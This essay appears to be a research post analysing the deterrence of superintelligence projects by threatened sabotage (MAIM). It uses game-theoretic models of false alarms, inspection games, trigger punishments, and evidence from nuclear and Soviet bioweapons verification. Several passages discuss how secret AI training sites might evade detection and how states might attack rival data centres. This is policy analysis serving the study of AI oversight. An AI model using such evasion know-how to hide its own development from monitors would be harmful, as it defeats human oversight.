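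Arnold mainly worries that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much and are harder to see. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior US officials. DeepSeek published its model, so the example is weaker evidence about secret projects than it looks, but it does show that people who watch the hardware can misjudge how capable the resulting AI will be. Baker and colleagues answer that, even after R1, the most advanced AI still needed thousands of specialised chips, so hardware remains worth watching.

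Progress could also come too fast for the watcher to collect evidence and act on it. The work may be spread across many laboratories and sites, which makes each piece easier to overlook. Arnold thinks monitoring is easier for China, because American laboratories have lax security and an open society is easier to spy on. The model would then need a different d for each side, whereas the running example uses the same d for both. Spying can itself cause a crisis, since the agents who monitor a project can also steal its secrets. Each state also has a reason to spread false information that makes its own progress look slower.

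Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They argue that this problem is not specific to MAIM, because states racing to superintelligence would fear and misread one another without it too. They also think rivals would have time to react, since most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months or years. They want states to monitor one another better, for example by verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

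The reply makes a good case that MAIM is not to blame for the errors. But a threat of sabotage has to work at whatever error rates exist, regardless of their cause, so Arnold's objection mostly still holds. The strongest part of the reply is the promise of better verification, which depends on states agreeing to let their rivals inspect their AI projects.

### Evidence on real error rates

Nobody has published a measured false-alarm rate or detection rate for secret AI projects. Researchers have instead studied what a watcher could look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The study judges that a site with the power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would be difficult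 to hide, but it cannot rule one out. It adds that public information gives little idea of what intelligence agencies can detect.

Electricity use is one possible clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which a state might supply off the grid with reactors like those on some aircraft carriers. The work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued, the same computing power would need only about 32 megawatts three years later, so an estimate of d based on electricity would soon be out of date. According to the same study, some methods of finding underground sites may not distinguish data centres from other construction, which would raise a.

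*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that no single detection method can rule out a secret undersea data centre, though the constant maintenance might give one away. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance but ranks them by informal judgement. None of this work estimates d.

Nuclear inspection has a longer record, but its best-known figure is a target rather than a measured result. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designs its inspections to have a 90–95% chance of noticing if a state diverts the most sensitive nuclear material from a declared site. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses that target to justify assuming a 10% miss rate for undeclared uranium enrichment, but activity at secret sites is harder to detect than diversion from declared ones.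 According to Baker, inspections under the IAEA's older agreements failed to reveal secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Some of Iraq's were next to buildings that inspectors were visiting.

Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems have had no known major failures, but a violation that stayed secret would not be in the record. These systems have also been tested only a few times. The worldwide network of sensors for nuclear explosions detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Even if those tests were a fair sample, six detections out of six would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 61%. A secret training run also produces nothing as conspicuous as an underground explosion.

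The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a large violation can last. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, as they were agreeing to a treaty that banned such weapons. Negotiators had dropped on-site verification from the text. The programme broke the treaty from the day it came into force in March 1975. *Biohazard*, an insider's account by Alibek, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Western governments got their first detailed account from a scientist who defected in October 1989.

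That is about 58 quarters. If the West had had an independent 50% chance of detecting the programme in each one, missing it for so long would have been practically impossible. Even at 1.2% per quarter, the chance of missing it throughout would have been only about half. We can't estimate the average detection rate from this one case, which is memorable because the secret lasted so long. But it does suggest that quarters are not independent. Secrecy that works this quarter will probably work next quarter too, so a watcher who has seen nothing for years should not assume that a violation would have come to light by now.

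Whether a violation counts as missed also depends on the threshold for detection. When anthrax killed people in a Soviet city in 1979, the government blamed tainted meat. American analysts doubted the story, as The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* recounts. They had grounds for suspicion but did not know the scale of what they were looking at, so the case counts as a detection only if suspicion is enough.

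The Soviet side made the opposite mistake. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports historians' finding that Soviet officials increased anthrax production partly because they wrongly believed the United States was still making it. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by spreading false stories. The false alarm thus helped enlarge a real violation that the United States was failing to detect. Iraq in 2003 is a better-known false alarm, but neither case gives a false-alarm rate, because nobody has counted how often analysts correctly concluded that nothing was wrong.

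AI will change the error rates as well. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap while flooding analysts with noise and disinformation. It is hard to say whether that would improve d more than it worsened a. Anyone using the model for a real decision should check whether its answer still holds if the error rates are much worse than the example's.

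### The danger of being seen

States often refuse inspections that could make monitoring more reliable, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. To be sure that a rival is complying, a state has to see much of what the rival is doing, which may also reveal where and how to attack it. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to reassure one state would endanger the other, so both keep arming even though they would prefer a deal.

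This problem is especially awkward for sabotage deterrence because inspections reveal what a saboteur needs to know. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is doing ordinary commercial work also learns where it is, how it gets its power and cooling, and perhaps which software controls them. Inspection therefore raises q, the chance that an attack succeeds, as well as d.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspections cut a from 5% to 2%, raise d from 50% to 80%, and give the watcher knowledge that raises q from 30% to 90%. If the watcher attacks after every alarm, a cheat's chance of losing its project in a given quarter rises from 15% to 72%. But an innocent state's chance of losing its project to a mistaken attack also rises, from 1.5% to 1.8%, even though there are fewer false alarms. Inspection makes an innocent state safer from mistakes only if it reduces a by a larger factor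 than it increases q. Inspection also costs money, which is treated separately in Gan's model. A rival that wants to get ahead may also use what it has learned to attack without waiting for an alarm.

Baker and colleagues are less worried about revealing locations. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and suggest that deterrence and physical shielding could protect data centres. But both superpowers also had missile submarines at sea, which would have survived an attack on the bases. A state whose AI programme depends on a few huge data centres may have no similar backup. Shielding also conflicts with MAIM, since Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation.

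An inspection system might run agreed tests on a model and report only whether it passed. This would reduce the fear of industrial spying, but inspectors would still need to know where the chips were.

The superpowers limited their exposure to inspection in their arms treaties. The Soviet Union refused inspections in the first nuclear arms agreements of the 1970s because it feared espionage. Later treaties allowed them, but Baker notes that START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, let either side suspend almost the whole monitoring system while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. If AI inspections came with a similar exemption, a and d would be at their worst during a crisis, when a watcher would be under the most pressure to act.

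## Deciding whether to act on an alarm

Suppose a watcher's analysts report that a rival is secretly pushing towards superintelligence. The report may be wrong, and acting on it would wreck an arrangement that might still be working, but ignoring it might let the rival win. The rival can foresee this dilemma, so the threat of sabotage restrains it only if it expects the watcher to act on an alarm.

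### Inspection games

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game, in which an inspector checks whether an inspectee is keeping a rule that the inspectee would gain by breaking. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the subject to Dresher and Kuhn, whose work in the early 1960s grew out of the wish to monitor arms agreements between the superpowers. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), Dresher limited the inspector to a fixed number of checks, for example on items from an assembly line or on earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

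The simplest interesting version has two periods and one inspection. The inspectee can break the rule once and can see whether the inspector has already used the visit. If the inspector always visits in the same period, the inspectee can safely cheat in the other. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general formula for the inspector's best plan. If the inspector gains as much from catching a cheat as it loses from missing one, it should visit in the first period with a probability of one third. The inspectee then does equally well whether it cheats at once or waits. Game theorists call a randomized plan like this a mixed strategy.

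In Dresher's zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Maschler dropped this assumption in 1966. Von Stengel explains that even a violation the inspector catches is usually worse for both sides than compliance, because it means the inspection regime has failed. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) adds that both players want to avoid false alarms. The same is true of AI projects. A watcher that discovers a secret advance would rather there had been none, and neither state gains from a crisis over an innocent data centre.

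*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the general problem as a statistical test. The inspector must decide from uncertain data whether the inspectee broke the rule, and it can make either of the two errors described earlier, a false alarm or a missed detection. Unlike in ordinary statistics, the inspectee can manipulate the data to hide what it is doing.

### Why a successful threat undermines itself

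If sabotage deterrence worked perfectly, no state would ever advance, and every alarm would be false. A watcher who knew this would gain nothing by acting on an alarm. But then the watched state could advance without fear of sabotage, and deterrence would fail.

Von Stengel uses the same reasoning to show that his inspection game has no equilibrium in which the inspectee is certain to comply while the inspector still has to ration its visits. If compliance were certain, the inspector would do best to stop inspecting, which would make a violation profitable. Certain cheating isn't stable either, because a watcher who expected it would act on every alarm, and at the running example's error rates the watched state would then do better to show restraint.

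Only mixed strategies remain, in which the watched state sometimes advances and the watcher sometimes responds. Governments need not actually choose at random, because the probabilities can represent each side's beliefs about the other, such as a rival's guess about which faction will win an argument in the cabinet.

### Solving the running example

In this version of the example, a single quarter decides the contest. The watcher is restraining its own AI programme and can respond only if it gets an alarm. It responds by restarting the programme, as in Gan's model, after which both states race and get 1.0 each. This happens even if the alarm was false, because the innocent state will race too once the watcher does. The calculations below are new and combine Gan's payoffs with the assumed error rates of a = 5% and d = 50%.

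After an alarm, the watcher's payoffs are:

| | Watcher responds | Watcher waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Watched state is advancing** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Watched state is restraining** | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Responding gains the watcher 0.4 if the alarm is true and loses it 1.5 if the alarm is false. Let p be the watcher's estimate, after the alarm, of the chance that the watched state is advancing. Responding pays if

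0.4p ≥ 1.5(1 − p), which means p ≥ 1.5/1.9, or about 79%.

This problem does not arise in Gan's model, where every discovery is true, so the watcher compares only the entries in the first row. Restarting recovers a share of strategic control worth 1.2 on average but adds 0.8 in spending and risk, so the watcher prefers it by 0.4. When alarms can be false, the watcher must weigh that gain against a possible loss almost four times as large.

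In equilibrium, the watched state advances about 27% of the time, the rate at which an alarm implies a 79% chance of an advance. An alarm multiplies the watcher's earlier odds of an advance by d/a, which is 10. The watcher needs odds of 1.5 to 0.4, or 3.75 to 1, after the alarm, so the odds beforehand must be 0.375 to 1. That is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. If the watched state advanced less often, the watcher would ignore every alarm, and advancing would be safe. If it advanced more often, the watcher would respond to every alarm, and advancing would no longer be worthwhile.

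The watcher's own behaviour has to leave the watched state with no clear preference either. Let r be the share of alarms that the watcher answers. A response reduces a restraining state's payoff from 2.5 to 1.0 and an advancing state's from 3.2 to 1.0. The two choices are equally good when

2.5 − 0.05r × 1.5 = 3.2 − 0.5r × 2.2,

which gives r = 0.7/1.025, or about 68%.

This deterrence is weak. An advance goes unanswered about 66% of the time, either because no alarm sounds or because the watcher ignores it. About 21% of responses hit a state that was keeping its word. The watcher's average payoff is 1.98, compared with 2.5 under mutual restraint. Responding and waiting are equally good for the watcher after an alarm, so its average payoff is the same as if it never responded: 0.727 × 2.5 + 0.273 × 0.6 = 1.98.

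More false alarms make matters much worse. If a rises to 20% while d stays at 50%, an alarm multiplies the odds of an advance by only 2.5. The odds before the alarm must then be 3.75/2.5, or 1.5 to 1, so the watched state advances 60% of the time. That is more than twice as often as before, even though the watcher answers about 88% of alarms.

A harsher penalty does not make the watched state advance less often. If a response left the watched state with nothing instead of 1.0, the watcher would need to answer only 47% of alarms to keep the watched state indifferent, but the watched state would still advance 27% of the time. That rate depends only on the strength of the evidence and on what the watcher stands to gain or lose by responding. To reduce it, the watcher needs better evidence or a response that harms the watcher less when the alarm is false.

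The threat to restart the race also becomes less credible as a race becomes more dangerous. In the example, the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race is 40%. At 50%, the watcher would have to be 95% sure that its rival had advanced before it raced too, and the watched state would advance about 64% of the time. Above 53%, the watcher would rather let its rival race alone than join in, even if it were certain of the advance. The game is then Chicken, and no improvement in monitoring can make the threat credible.

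### What commitment is worth

Now suppose the watcher can commit in advance to answering 68% of alarms. The watched state then gets the same average payoff from advancing as from restraining. If the watcher commits to a slightly higher rate, such as 69%, restraint becomes the better choice, so the watched state restrains.

The watcher now loses payoff only when it responds to false alarms. Its average payoff is 2.5 − 0.05 × 0.68 × 1.5, or about 2.45, compared with 1.98 without commitment. The watcher's gain does not reduce the watched state's payoff, which is about 2.45 in both cases. Von Stengel proves that in inspection games generally, an inspector who can commit inspects with the same probability as one who cannot, but the inspectee complies and the inspector is better off. In games with several inspections, the inspectee complies until the inspector has used them all.

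Maschler imagined the inspector committing with a roulette wheel whose odds the inspectee could check. This is easy to accept for choosing whom to inspect, because an unnecessary inspection does little harm. Sabotage deterrence would require a similar commitment to attack. Because the watched state is complying, every alarm is false, and the watcher knows it. A government that had promised to respond anyway would have a strong incentive to look for an excuse not to. Concern for its reputation might make it keep its promise if the two states expected to meet again, so repetition could substitute for formal commitment.

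A watcher that can commit must also decide how much evidence to require. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, analysed this for inspectors who announce their test beforehand and sometimes raise false alarms. Let B be what a violator loses if caught, G what it gains if it escapes, and F what an innocent inspectee loses to a false alarm. If the inspector acts on every alarm, the inspectee complies when

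dB − (1 − d)G ≥ aF.

The left side is the average loss from cheating, and the right side is the average loss from being honest and unlucky. In the running example B = 1.5, G = 0.7 and F = 1.5, so the condition becomes

2.2d − 1.5a ≥ 0.7.

With d fixed at 50%, this holds only while a is below 0.4/1.5, or about 27%. Above that, holding back reduces the watched state's risk of sabotage so little that it does better to advance, even if the watcher answers every alarm. Commitment cannot restore deterrence then because the evidence is too weak.

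The condition also limits how strict the test can be. On the example's ROC curve, the strictest test that still deters has a false-alarm rate of about 1.9% and a detection rate of about 33%. A committed watcher who answered every alarm from this test would get a payoff of 2.47, slightly more than it gets by answering 68% of alarms from the looser test. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only 25% of advances, too few to deter anyone. The watcher should therefore require strong evidence, but not near-certainty, and always act on it.

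Avenhaus and Okada also note that if delay does no harm, the inspector should wait for all the evidence before deciding. A watcher in a race to superintelligence can seldom wait that long, because the rival may finish first.

If the watcher responds with sabotage, the attack may fail. Assume that a successful attack leaves both states racing with 1.0 each, and that a failed one changes nothing. To deter the watched state, at least 68% of alarms must then lead to a successful attack. Even if the watcher attacks after every alarm, sabotage must work at least 68% of the time. If the watcher attacks after only four alarms in five, sabotage must work at least 85% of the time.

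### Attacking on ambiguous evidence

The closest model of a preventive attack on noisy evidence comes from research on nuclear proliferation. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that may secretly build weapons and a rival that may attack before the weapons are ready. If the rival can see what the state is doing, the threat of attack deters the state from arming, and there is no war. If the rival cannot see clearly, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the rival with finished weapons. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that were not arming.

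The running example gives the same result with the sabotage payoffs introduced earlier, in which a successful attack returns both states to mutual restraint. An attack that works with probability q raises the watcher's average payoff by 1.9q if the target was advancing, and gains it nothing if the target was restraining. Either way, the watcher pays the cost of the attack, k, and suffers whatever damage the target does in return, b. Attacking therefore pays if

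p ≥ (k + b) / 1.9q.

Suppose, using invented values, that an attack usually works (q = 90%), has little downside for the watcher (k + b = 0.2), and does the target extra harm of h = 1. The watcher then needs to be only 12% sure that its rival is advancing before it attacks. This low downside makes the threat believable, and the watched state advances just 1% of the time, compared with 27% when the watcher's response was to restart the race. But 88% of the attacks now hit a state that was showing restraint.

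Debs and Monteiro use the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 as their main case. In an October 2002 assessment, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed. International inspectors had returned to Iraq, and shortly before the invasion the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no sign of a revived programme. After the war, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

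Debs and Monteiro argue that the war shows how a powerful state can come to attack a weaker one on ambiguous evidence. American leaders did not need to be sure, because they expected to win easily and greatly feared a nuclear-armed Iraq. In the formula, likewise, weak evidence is enough when k + b is low. The case cannot prove the model right, because the Bush administration had other motives for removing Saddam Hussein. It is also a poor guide to how the United States and China would treat each other, because b is much larger when the target is a nuclear-armed rival that could do far more damage in return than Iraq could.

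### Would a government really strike?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible. To carry it out, a state would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in a nuclear-armed rival's homeland. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about the rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He also fears that two states watching each other this closely would live in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

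These objections conflict, because there would be no hair trigger if everyone knew that neither state would ever strike. Both can hold only if a government's willingness to strike is hard to predict, perhaps because it is low in normal times and rises sharply in a panic. That would be the worst combination for deterrence, because the threat would be too weak to restrain a rival in advance but could still start a war by mistake.

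How much of Mazarr's case applies depends on the kind of attack. The table compares three kinds, using invented numbers and the formulas above. The fifth column shows how sure the watcher must be before attacking. The last column shows how much more a state expects to lose if it advances than if it restrains itself, assuming the watcher attacks after every alarm. With d = 50% and a = 5%, this difference is q(0.65 + 0.45h), and it must be at least 0.7 to deter a state from advancing.

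| Attack | Chance it works (q) | Cost to the watcher (k + b) | Extra harm to the target (h) | Sureness needed | Added loss from advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covert tampering** | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11% | 0.35 (too little) |
| **Open cyberattack** | 70% | 0.6 | 1 | 45% | 0.77 (enough) |
| **Missile strikes** | 90% | 2 | 2 | Never worthwhile | 1.40 (enough) |

A threat of covert tampering is credible, but the tampering would do too little damage to deter. Missile strikes would do enough damage, but the watcher would regret launching them even if it were certain that the watched state had advanced. Mazarr's objection is strongest against these strikes. With these numbers, the threat of an open cyberattack is both credible and harmful enough, and the watched state would advance only about 8% of the time. The credibility of MAIM largely depends on whether any real form of sabotage would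 seriously harm the watched state while leaving the watcher only moderately worse off, which is an empirical question.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that states can find such options by climbing the escalation ladder, and they expect little reluctance on the lowest rungs. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when the stakes are low. They concede that governments do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect norms to change once officials understand the danger. Mutual assured destruction, they argue, would also have seemed absurd in 1930.

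The ladder is a good answer to the claim that a watcher must choose between war and doing nothing, but it is less useful if mild attacks fail. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that developers could remove the lower and middle rungs by tightening physical security and using AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software. They illustrate the danger of having only missiles left with a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training a record-breaking system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has started hiding its work. The state considers firing missiles at the site to uphold deterrence, and so risks a nuclear war.

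This could happen even if some projects were not secure. A state without good hackers might see force as its only option while its better-equipped allies still had milder ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even countries with leading cyber forces have made few very damaging cyberattacks in wartime. This may partly reflect restraint, but it is a reason to doubt that states already have the tool in the middle row of the table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence is worse than the alternative, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater.

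Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state reveals its intentions by protecting its project. If they are right, protection would make the watcher more confident that an alarm was true. But it may be a weak sign of guilt, since an innocent laboratory also has good reason to guard its models against thieves. Protection also lowers q and pushes the watcher towards attacks with greater downsides, so the watcher needs more confidence before acting. Whether protection makes the watcher more willing to strike depends on which rises more, the confidence it has or the confidence it needs, and nobody has measured either effect.

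The other side's reaction matters too, because retaliation is part of the cost. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims about a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives each a rough personal probability, assuming the earlier claims hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
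- China then takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. Delaney's main reason to expect China to act is that it could not trust any American promise about how the United States would use superintelligence, since nothing could enforce the promise afterwards. But China would fear escalation, might expect to catch up by stealing or copying American models, and has never used force against civilian projects on American soil. He thinks the United States would probably back down because its public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. Hawks might still prevail if giving in looked weak, and American leaders might think China was bluffing because so many of its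 past "final warnings" came to nothing.

The part of this estimate most relevant to deterrence is the 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China sees the danger and acts effectively. In the running example, about 34% of advances must meet a successful response for restraint to be the better choice. Although 42% is above that threshold, the comparison overstates the case for MAIM, because a cheat in the example loses its whole advantage and a six-month delay is a much milder penalty. A state that expected to recover from the delay and still win would have less reason to hold back. Delaney's numbers are also one analyst's judgement, and changing each by ten percentage points can move the overall estimate from 25% to as low as 15% or as high as about 39%.

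MAIM's vague red line also makes the threat easier to doubt, and Delaney suggests that the United States could exploit it by enlarging its projects in steps too small to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The mathematics partly supports this reply, because a committed watcher who answers about two alarms in three can deter as well as one who always responds. The watched state therefore doesn't have to be certain of an attack to be deterred.

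That defence applies to doubt about whether the watcher will respond. Doubt about what counts as an advance is harder to defend, because a state that doesn't know which projects will provoke an attack cannot protect itself by avoiding them. In the model, this raises a and lowers d, both of which weaken the deterrent. An attack on a power grid is also much easier to recognise than a step towards fully automated research.

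Mazarr proposes the opposite policy, in which the United States and China formally promise *not* to attack each other's AI projects and make their own societies and infrastructure harder to harm. In the running example, this promise would be disastrous, because a watcher that never responds lets its rival advance alone and collect the 3.2. Mazarr rejects the premise behind that figure because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance brings lasting dominance. If he is right, the temptation to advance alone is much smaller than 0.7, and threats of sabotage may cause more danger than they prevent. But if a short lead can become permanent, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, his proposal gives up the only available penalty for advancing alone.

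The state under threat can make commitments as well. For people who would rather see the United States race than submit to sabotage, Delaney's list of policies includes a credible American promise to retaliate severely. In the model this raises b. For the open cyberattack in the table, raising the watcher's total cost from 0.6 to 1.4 would be enough to make the attack not worth carrying out, however strong the evidence. For those who prefer MAIM, Delaney suggests building data centres far from cities and military sites, which keeps b low because an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. A government can therefore strengthen or weaken its rival's threat by choosing where to build and what to promise, even before an alarm is raised.

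## Setting punishments that survive false alarms

In the single-quarter game, a watcher that thought an alarm was false had no reason to act on it, and its rival could exploit that. When rivals will face each other again next quarter, the response to today's alarm also shapes what each can expect later. If the rivalry continues indefinitely and every alarm is public, a government may have good reason to punish even when it is sure that nobody has cheated.

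### Why cartels punish the innocent

The idea comes from the economics of price-fixing. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to keep output low so that prices stay high. Each firm could profit by secretly selling more. Firms can't see each other's output, but they all see the market price, which falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

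In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every firm can work out that a low price reflects weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. A single firm can't gain by sitting out the price war either, since competing is its best reply while the others compete.

For AI, the trigger is an alarm and the price war is a return to racing. In the single-quarter game, the watcher had to be 79% sure of an advance before it would race, because waiting might preserve the rival's restraint. Under a trigger strategy, the rival has seen the same alarm and is about to race, so a state gets 0.6 if it waits and 1.0 if it races. This makes the threat to race credible without any commitment, as long as each government expects the other to follow the rule.

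That expectation is fragile. After a false alarm, both governments would do better to skip the punishment, and they can talk to each other and agree to do so. But if each expects to negotiate its way out of every punishment, the threat no longer deters. A treaty could help by ending the pause automatically after an alarm, so that the governments would need a new agreement to avoid the punishment.

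Green and Porter interpret a sudden price collapse followed by a recovery as a period of losses that keeps a cartel going, whereas economists had usually read it as a sign that the cartel had broken down. Their example is American rail freight in the 1880s, where Porter's estimates imply roughly one price war a year, each lasting about ten weeks. They call this "presumptive evidence" for the theory, which is fair, since other explanations could fit the same prices.

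The theory also requires an industry stable enough for firms to form accurate expectations about one another. AI fits this condition badly because costs, capabilities and the number of serious competitors all change within a few quarters.

### How large the penalty must be

A repeated game allows endless possible plans, since a state's next move could depend on everything that has happened so far. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, found a way to avoid searching through them all. They treat each period as a single decision combined with a promised payoff from the next period onwards, which depends on the signal. A promise is believable only if some equilibrium delivers it. One can therefore start with a list of possible payoffs that is too broad, remove every payoff that today's choices and promises from the list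 cannot support, and repeat until no more can be removed. The payoffs left on the list are the equilibrium payoffs.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti also prove that this set never shrinks as players become more patient, and that after each signal it is enough to promise either one of the best available futures or one of the worst. Economists call the second result the "bang-bang" property. A watcher designing a deterrent can therefore concentrate on two futures, continued restraint and a return to racing.

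The calculations that follow are new and combine Gan's payoffs with the assumed error rates. Take one watched state, and let X be the future payoff it loses after an alarm, valued in today's terms. Advancing adds (d − a)X to its expected penalty and gains it T − C. The state complies if

(d − a)X ≥ T − C.

In the running example, this condition is 0.45X ≥ 0.7, so the penalty X must be at least 1.56. The condition only has to rule out cheating for one quarter and then returning to restraint, because if that never benefits a state, cheating for longer doesn't either.

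A state that complies still pays X after every false alarm. With the smallest penalty that deters, its average payoff per quarter is C − a(T − C)/(d − a), which simplifies to

C − (T − C)/(d/a − 1).

For the example this is 2.5 − 0.7/9, or about 2.42. False alarms lower the state's payoff by 0.08 a quarter, and more patience would not reduce this loss, because δ does not appear in the formula. Within this scheme, only a higher likelihood ratio or a smaller temptation would.

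If the evidence is poor enough, the false alarms use up the whole benefit of restraint. The average payoff stays above the racing payoff R only if

d/a > 1 + (T − C)/(C − R),

which is about 1.47 here. With d at 50%, the false-alarm rate could rise to about 34% before restraint became pointless for a very patient state. A less patient one needs better evidence, because the most it can lose is the difference between restraint and racing in every later quarter. At δ = 0.95 that loss is worth about 27 in the example, far more than the 1.56 required. It would be too small only if δ fell below about 0.52.

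### When both states watch each other

Now suppose each state watches the other, and any alarm about either one sends both back to racing. If both hold back, the chance of at least one alarm in a quarter is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If one advances, the chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5%. Advancing therefore raises the risk of a return to racing by 42.75 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least 0.7/0.4275, or about 1.64, to deter it.

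Let v be a state's average payoff, counted from a quarter of restraint. Each quarter of racing costs it v − 1.0. If racing lasts two quarters, then

v = 2.5 − 0.0975 × (0.95 + 0.95²) × (v − 1.0),

which gives v = 2.27. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths. To deter, the expected loss in the second column has to be at least 0.7.

| Quarters of racing after an alarm | Extra expected loss from cheating | Average payoff if both comply |
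|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 (too little) | Not an equilibrium |
| **2** | 1.01 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 2.12 |
| 8 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| For ever | 4.27 | 1.53 |

Racing for one quarter is too mild a punishment to deter cheating, however patient the states are. Two quarters are enough to make both states comply, so every punishment then follows a false alarm, and a longer one would only add to their losses. A false alarm ends restraint after about ten quarters on average, so two states that never cheat would still spend about a sixth of their time racing. If they raced forever after the first alarm, they would lose about two thirds of what restraint gains them over racing.

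Two quarters of racing is also slightly more than deterrence requires. The states could race for one quarter after every alarm and use a public lottery to add a second quarter in 30% of cases. That would be just enough to deter cheating and would raise the average payoff to 2.34, though two governments seem unlikely to settle such a question by lottery.

Relaxing the pact might be more practical. Green and Porter note that the best cartel does not cut output all the way to the monopoly level, because a slightly looser deal reduces the temptation to cheat and so needs fewer or shorter price wars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting both states do limited capability research lowered C to 2.45 but cut the gain from cheating to 0.4. One quarter of racing would then deter cheating, and the average payoff would be 2.33 instead of 2.27, so the strictest pause may not be the best one to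 enforce.

Governments cannot measure each other's patience (δ), so a rule that worked only at δ = 0.95 would be of little use. Two quarters of racing deter any state whose δ is above about 0.71, but below 0.55 even permanent racing fails. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that work across a range of δ, and finds that this requirement becomes more restrictive as monitoring gets worse and is most restrictive when signals are private.

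A watcher can also reduce the damage from false alarms by demanding stronger evidence and punishing more harshly. A passage by Pearce, reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), gives the reason: milder punishment after weaker evidence wastes more, because weak evidence separates good behaviour from bad less well. The ROC curve used earlier for the running example shows how much this matters:

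| False-alarm and detection rates | Quarters of racing needed | Average gap between false collapses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% | 2 | 10 quarters | 2.27 |
| 1%, 25% | 3 | 50 quarters | 2.42 |
| 0.1%, 7% | 9 | 500 quarters | 2.48 |

The strictest of the three tests is the best by this measure, but it takes more than three years on average to detect a continuing secret advance. This delay barely counts against it in the model, because a cheater gains the same 0.7 each quarter and never gets closer to winning.

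### Making only the suspect pay

Racing in response to an alarm hurts the accuser as much as the accused. The firms in Green and Porter's model can't avoid this problem, because they can't tell from a low price who overproduced, and a price war hurts them all. Alarms about AI projects usually point to a suspect, so the accuser can choose a punishment that does itself less harm.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) show in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that, under certain conditions, sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible payoffs that leave each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it. The central condition is that cheating by one player never produces the same pattern of evidence as cheating by another. The running example satisfies this condition, since an advance by one state makes alarms about that state more likely and leaves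 alarms about the other unchanged. A worldwide shortage of advanced chips would not satisfy it if the shortage showed only that somebody was buying chips, and not who.

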